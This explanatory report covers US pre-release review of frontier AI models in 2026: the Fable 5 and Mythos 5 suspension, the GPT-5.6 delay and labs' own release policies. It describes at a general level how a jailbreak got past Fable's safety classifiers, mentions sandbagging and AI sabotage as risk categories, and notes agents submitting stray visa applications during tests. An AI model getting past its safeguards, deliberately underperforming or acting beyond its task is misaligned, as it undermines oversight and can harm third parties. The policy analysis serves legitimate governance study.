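# Pre-release review of frontier AI models: triggers, evidence, time limits and competitor objections

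## What a pre-release review gate is

A pre-release review gate is a check on an artificial intelligence model, made before users get access, that can delay, restrict or block its release. Some gates are required by law, and others are voluntary. The gates discussed here apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the United States, interest in such gates rose in spring 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model it described as powerful at finding security flaws in software, and declined to release it publicly. By May the Trump administration, which had favoured fewer restraints on the industry, was considering federal reviews before launch, as Ticong reported in *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (2026).

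### The steps of a launch

A launch starts with training, in which the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The result is a set of files on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can still stop the run or shelve the model. Training and testing can touch the outside world all the same. Between May and August 2026 Anthropic's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk retold in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In October three US agencies published voluntary advice on incidents of this sort. One recommendation, in the summary that The Vanguard USA gave in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to start or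 resume a training run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

Internal deployment comes next. This is the developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it, for example to write code. The developer can switch the model off at any moment, but a gate only at the public launch misses this step. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

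The model may then go to trusted partners, which are selected organisations that get it before the public does. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026 it extended access to roughly 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries while still limiting wider availability, as TechTarget reported in *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Opening a model to successively larger groups is called a staged release. At the partner stage the developer can still close accounts, but it cannot take back what partners have already learned from the model.

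The public usually uses a model through a chat application or a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to it. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can still withdraw the model after launch. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. After a withdrawal, an attacker who used the model in its first week still has whatever it produced, and customers who built products on it lose their service.

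Some developers also publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. This release can't be reversed, because the developer can delete the file from its own site but copies on other people's machines keep working. The owners of those machines can run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it to refuse less. A reviewer who wants to stop an open-weight model therefore has to act before the upload. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect without a decision to release them, so the October guidance also advises watching the channels through which an agent could copy them.

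### Four strengths of review

Gates differ a good deal in what the reviewer may do with what it learns.

| Strength | What the developer does | What the reviewer can do | If the reviewer does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Reports that a model is coming | Ask questions, prepare | Release goes ahead |
| Early access for testers | Hands over the model for a period before launch | Test it and advise | Release goes ahead |
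| Conditional clearance | Hands over the model and carries out required changes | Attach conditions to the release | Depends on the rule for missed deadlines |
| Approval with power to block | Applies, and waits for a decision | Refuse the release | Release waits, unless the law provides otherwise |

Notification burdens the developer least and gives the reviewer the least power. It allows time to prepare, for instance to warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but does not delay the launch.

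Early access for testers is the form of pre-release review with the longest record in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before public release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. These agreements are voluntary, and early access does not in itself give a tester power to stop a launch.

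The clearest current model of conditional clearance is a proposal, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to covered models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. They could generally deploy a model only after implementing the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

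Approval with power to block comes in two forms. Under a licensing scheme, no model may be released until the reviewer approves it, as in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Under a veto, the reviewer can block a particular model that looks too dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary this power and also set safety standards that every covered model must meet. Hashim and colleagues count a third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, among those that would let the government block a model, although it contains no binding federal safety standards.

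A review gate can bind developers more tightly in practice than in law. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at the compliance firm TrustNet, told TechTarget that participation in a voluntary review can become an unofficial requirement. De Mooy goes further in an opinion piece, suggesting that US laboratories had probably calculated that resisting government pressure would be worse for them than complying. Neither offers direct evidence of the companies' reasoning, but an incentive to participate is plausible for any developer that sells to government or to customers who treat a federal review as a mark of trust.

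### Three kinds of reviewer

The developer reviews any model first and has the fullest access to it. It can also hold a model back without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did when it said it would withhold wider release of Mythos-class models until it had stronger safeguards. The weakness of developer review is that the developer loses revenue and ground to rivals with every week of delay.

An outside auditor is a private organisation that examines the model or the developer's controls. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor's independence depends heavily on who can dismiss it. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that developers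 can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy and research body, wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Gottheimer objects that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

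The third possible reviewer is the state. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre behind the May 2026 agreements, does much of the testing. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Its current name, according to its NIST page, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it is industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its British counterpart, researches model safety and has typically tested new models before their public release.

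State reviewers can have clearances and legal backing, but they may lack money or access. The Associated Press found that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The British institute depends on developers' consent for access. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September without first submitting it to the institute. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

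The strength of a review does not depend on who conducts it. A developer can impose an absolute stop on itself, while a government may have the right only to examine the model. The work can also be divided. Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, independent verification organisations would do the testing and the government would have the power to block release.

### Six choices in every gate

The designer of a gate must first decide whether to review models at all. Any reviewer will sometimes release a model it should have stopped (a false clearance) and sometimes delay a model it should have released (a false hold). A gate is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm caused by its delays, including delays to models that turn out to be harmless.

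The next choice is the trigger, the fact that brings a model under review. It may be the amount of computation used in training, a test score, an update to an existing model or a report of a flaw. In the United States, review applies to a "covered frontier model", Executive Order 14409's term for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), leaves the designation to the director of the NSA. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that developers should expect to have to ask the government whether a model qualifies, because the test is secret. De Mooy thinks this much secrecy is unnecessary. Export control officials have for decades published simple thresholds, such as key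 lengths for encryption, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

Reviewers consider evidence about what the model can do and about its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and other measures that limit harmful use. A jailbreak gets the model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. To assess the model's capabilities separately from its safeguards, testers need a version with its protections reduced. The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* that developers supply CAISI with such versions.

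Two further measures connect test results to harm. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. A tester might give the same task to two similar groups, let only one use the model, and compare the results. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model may help a novice a great deal compared with having no AI, yet add little marginal risk if a freely downloadable model already gives the same help.

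Someone must then decide by some standard, such as a fixed test score, a judgment that the benefits exceed the risks, or an official's discretion. De Mooy treats the choice of standard as the difference between a governance process, with published thresholds and accountable outcomes, and a system that rests on relationships and politics.

The fifth choice is how long the review may last. According to reports that TechTarget cites, an early draft of the US order gave the government up to 90 days, which the final version cut to 30. Developers plan launches months ahead around customers and competitors, so even a month matters to them. A time limit also needs a default on expiry, which determines whether the model is released or stays on hold if the reviewer has not decided in time. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would let the developer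 deploy if the government did not finish in time.

Last, the designer has to decide who may object. Competitors often understand a new model better than officials do, but they also profit from its delay. A review can affect competition even if no competitor objects, because established developers can withstand a delay more easily than small ones, as Horwitz pointed out.

### Public-interest review

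A reviewer can check whether a model works well or whether the applicant has followed the rules. In a public-interest review, the reviewer also weighs the effects on third parties, people who neither make nor buy the product. In merger control, for example, a competition authority considers how a deal would affect customers and suppliers outside the merging companies, regardless of whether the deal is good for the companies themselves. It may allow the merger, ask the companies to sell part of the business first, or try to stop the deal.

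For a frontier model, the third party could be a rural hospital that has never dealt with the developer but runs software with a flaw the model can find. A better product might be more dangerous to that hospital, and a developer with perfect paperwork might still put it at risk. The hospital may also benefit from the release, because its own defenders could use the model to find and repair the flaw. A reviewer who takes the public interest seriously therefore has to count the harm from delay as well as the harm from release. A rival's lost sales are also a real effect on a third party, but they do not by themselves show harm to the public.

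### The position in December 2026

In the United States, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. China requires developers to file with the authorities, while the European Union imposes reporting duties without requiring prior approval. The American framework was still unpublished on 10 September, a month after officials completed it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the window is too short to find the risks. Congress may yet replace the arrangement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy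 Roundup* (2026), and bills that would let the government block releases are pending. The Associated Press expects these bills to be hard to pass because legislation moves slowly and the president is hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. Trump's AI task force, set up on 4 October with 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, is due to report at the start of February 2027.

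## How the US government halted one launch and delayed another in 2026

Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release and asked OpenAI to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6. Officials handled both cases without a review procedure because they were still writing the one President Trump had ordered on 2 June.

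### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a voluntary procedure and a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, meaning skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can choose to share very little.

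Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can first ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partner stage has a defensive purpose, and elsewhere in the order Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

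The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Section 3 sets no minimum or maximum time for the partner stage and no standard for leaving it. It gives the government no power to refuse a release, so a developer could go ahead after 30 days whatever the testers found. Trump added a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer covers only that section. Agencies kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

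### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

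The government had seen Fable before the launch. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that the government had not objected. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had meanwhile made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order. These accounts can all be true, because without a written procedure or a formal decision, Anthropic could take silence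 as clearance while officials considered the test still under way.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 to administration officials. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

The two sides describe the following hours differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. Eastern call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not comply in that time. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

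Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, but it did not order a shutdown. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the document, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone worldwide, which amounted to the full withdrawal officials had asked for earlier that day. The legal basis for the letter was new, and a customer soon challenged the letter in court.

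### The dispute over the evidence

The government's known evidence was Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials had reason to take any such finding seriously. Fable is Mythos with more safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account could use those capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that administration officials maintained the bypass did unlock dangerous capabilities. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber capabilities of the more advanced model.

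Anthropic denied this from the start. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that a demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After two more weeks with the report, it published a comparison showing that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

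Anthropic also explained why its safeguards had blocked such harmless work. Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets past the block on requests in this margin, while a narrow but harmful one produces a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said that the reported technique fell within the margin and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by 30 June.

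The comparison is good evidence about the tasks in the report, but weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the same technique. Eight other models can do the tested tasks, so the results reveal little about tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic stated in its post that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it reported no trial of the bypass on those harder tasks. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a large commercial interest in the result.

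Two outside opinions support it, with qualifications. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of line with the report. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's summary of a government finding. CAISI's own reasoning is harder to find because officials told it to pause public reports of its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

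The White House's public reply focused more on Anthropic's conduct than on the technical comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had identified the jailbreak. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In the post, which Tom's Hardware reproduced, Sacks said his account came from conversations inside and outside government. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

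A senior official used the word "recklessness" to Fox Business. The outlet also relayed a claim that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there had been a retreat, said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and insisted that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and no record of the calls is public. The two sides may agree on much of what happened. An official who thinks there is an emergency may take a company's request for evidence before withdrawing a product as a refusal, even if the company believes it is cooperating.

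The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* gave a different explanation, reporting suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Lutnick later wrote of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a controlled item ends up with a forbidden user. But the export rule he had invoked also uses that term, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) shows, so the phrase does little to confirm the suspicion. Anthropic mentioned no such access in either post.

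The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute in which the company raised concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was contesting the designation in court. Sacks wrote that anyone who connected the export controls with those disputes was wrong. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* countered that the history made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. A published explanation in June would have let outsiders judge the motive. An independent check inside government might also have helped, but S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the action had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one.

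Anthropic's broader objection was that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nearly all new launches would stop, because every safeguard in the industry is open to some such jailbreak. But in the same statement it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

That complaint has force if the 12 June letter is read as a general rule, but an administration official gave Axios a narrower reading. The official said other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. So officials were applying a kind of capability threshold, though nobody outside the government could see where it lay. The threshold also does not address Anthropic's point about marginal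 risk, because what matters to an attacker is what the model will do with its safeguards on.

### How access returned

Anthropic and the administration held daily virtual meetings after the first contact, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington. The government eased the controls on Mythos 5 first and kept those on Fable 5 in place. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

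Mythos returned first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable. The likely reason is that Commerce could name every organisation that would get Mythos, whereas the parties were arguing about Fable's protection against misuse by strangers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable to target the behaviour described in the report. The company says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

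Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to future models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff to help test them. It promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

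It is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests the June finding would score low on at least the first criterion. Anthropic has pointed out that no such scale existed when officials had to decide on 12 June.

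Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, he tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, in a letter seen by Reuters. He wrote on X that the withdrawal followed an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) also quoted him on ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a vague term.

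The new classifier probably explains only part of the reversal. It removed a very small danger if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, or closed one route into a dangerous model if the officials were right, and Anthropic expects people to find other routes. The promises of early access and quick reporting more directly address the officials' complaint that the company had not taken them seriously. Lutnick has not said publicly which change was decisive.

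According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. Users regained access to Fable a day later, on 1 July. Some defenders waited longer for Mythos 5; on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in what it called a limited preview for trusted partners. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. It limited the release at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. The company's statement appears in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. OpenAI's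 chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news" in a post and said the company had planned an open launch that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and the public release followed on 9 July.

Much less is known about the evidence here than in the Fable case. OpenAI's statement refers to a preview of plans and capabilities, which could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of hands-on testing. OpenAI's 2024 testing agreement covered major new models before and after release, so CAISI may well have examined GPT-5.6. But as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, such agreements did not provide for publishing what the testers find. Neither the request nor the go-ahead came with a published test result, threshold or account of what had changed between 26 June and 9 July. The partners may have used the time to find and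 fix flaws in their own systems, which would be a good reason for the delay, but this is a guess based on the purpose of the partner stage in the order.

The hold on GPT-5.6 also fell outside the 30-day window that Trump had described. That window comes before trusted partners get the model, but the hold came after they had it and before the public release, a stage for which section 3 sets no time limit. A developer could in principle give the government its full 30 days, release the model to partners, and then be asked to wait again.

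OpenAI complied with the request and did not object to showing its models to the government, but it did object to such requests becoming normal. In the announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, it called the limited preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and on a "repeatable process" for later releases. Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. The objection is practical, because a developer that must negotiate each launch can't tell customers when they will get a product or find out in advance what would satisfy the reviewer.

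Whether OpenAI could have refused is disputed. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat, and that a programme is voluntary in name only if companies expect punishment for declining. A person familiar with the events made a similar point to Axios the day after the Fable shutdown, calling it a de facto licensing regime. The timing makes this plausible, and Altman's post suggests he did not want to wait, but it is still an inference about motives. OpenAI was negotiating the terms of future reviews with the same officials and had its own reasons to cooperate, and no one has produced evidence of a threat against it. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

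### The August framework and its secrecy

Both companies wanted a regular procedure, and officials finished one by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the final version with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nvidia staff also attended.

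The White House did not publish the framework's text. The order makes the cyber benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. It quoted an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents.

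Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them, above all in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but the framework does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public one.

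That last request makes sense after the Fable case, where the argument was about safeguards that developers add and adjust late in their work. A tester who sees only an early version can measure what the model can do but not how well its final safeguards hold. The drawback of testing late is that problems are found close to launch, when repairs are most disruptive.

Other parts of the framework are harder to reconcile with the order. Trump's order had the NSA director designate models based on their cyber capability, as measured by a benchmark. The framework's phrase "national security risks" could cover much more, such as biological weapons, but the framework excludes open models, which the order does not. The missing text may reconcile the two, but until someone publishes it, developers outside the meetings can't tell whether their models are covered. Axios' sources said many companies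 with less advanced systems will probably be left out.

The secrecy may also deter developers from joining the voluntary scheme. Semafor reported that companies that had not been briefed might not opt in because they know too little about it. Officials had told AI firms that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy. The Center for American Progress, on the left, takes a similar view and worries about favouritism. It argues that without public rules for choosing trusted partners, a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a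 choice. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, and a coalition letter made a similar complaint.

It is not known whether the next big launches went through the framework. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, according to the company. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, Business Today reported. Both launches resemble the partner stage in the order, but developers also stage releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos before the order existed. The best evidence is the White House's reported request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request suggests that the government was testing new models, or planned to, but does not show under what procedure.

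The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework is not known to have been published since.

By then the administration's public effort had moved to the accord that six companies signed on 29 September, which the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting reported in early December, the signatories agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The Reuters report on the meeting does not mention the June order's framework.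 The order still stands in December 2026, so developers can offer their models for review under terms that the public has not seen.

### The two cases side by side

The day counts below start when access was lost or limited and end when it returned. They exclude any time the developers spent on government testing before launch.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of a jailbreak, two days after launch | A preview of the models to the government before launch |
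| Evidence | Amazon's report, in which Fable identified software flaws and wrote one exploit demonstration; Anthropic reproduced the results with weaker models | No published test results |
| Decider | Commerce Secretary Lutnick, by letter, without interagency review | OpenAI, at the request of the administration, which later approved the broad launch |
| Published reasons | None from Commerce on 12 June; a short reference to diversion risks on 30 June | None beyond the government's request |
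| Days lost | 19 for Fable users; 14 for the first approved Mythos users, more for others | 13 between limited and public release |
| Remedy | A new classifier, promises of early access and reporting, and an approved list for the first return of Mythos | A period with trusted partners only; no known change to the models |

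## How laboratories review and hold back their own models

Well before officials intervened in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had their own rules for deciding whether a model was fit to launch. These rules are company policy, so each company interprets its own and can rewrite them.

### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could widen existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new routes. In biology, this is roughly the difference between helping a novice make a known threat and helping an expert develop a new one. The levels apply to biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.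 OpenAI put other dangers, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, in a research category because it lacked good ways to measure them.

OpenAI does not deploy a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model it rates Critical, this requirement applies from development onward, whether or not the company plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

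How strict the framework is depends on how OpenAI interprets the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An executive who accepts a filter that stops 90% of attacks and one who insists on 99% could both claim to be following it.

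OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The justification depends on marginal risk, meaning the risk the adjustment would add to what the rival's system already poses, and OpenAI itself would assess that risk.

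### Anthropic's thresholds and sign-off

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that later leads to catastrophe.

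The last threshold is for automated research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The company has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers hacking, although hacking was the main worry about Mythos, the model involved in the company's longest known hold of 2026. OpenAI's framework does cover cyber capabilities.

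At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls for users who get exemptions, paid searches for jailbreaks and security around the weights. At the higher thresholds, the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One recommendation, for automated research, is that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

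Staff experts write up the evidence in a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment or development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. But if their case depends heavily on marginal risk, such as the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

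The policy ties risk reporting only loosely to model releases. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, and a separate analysis when it launches a significantly more capable model. If it uses a riskier model only internally, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime. Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for it. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a launch.

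### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

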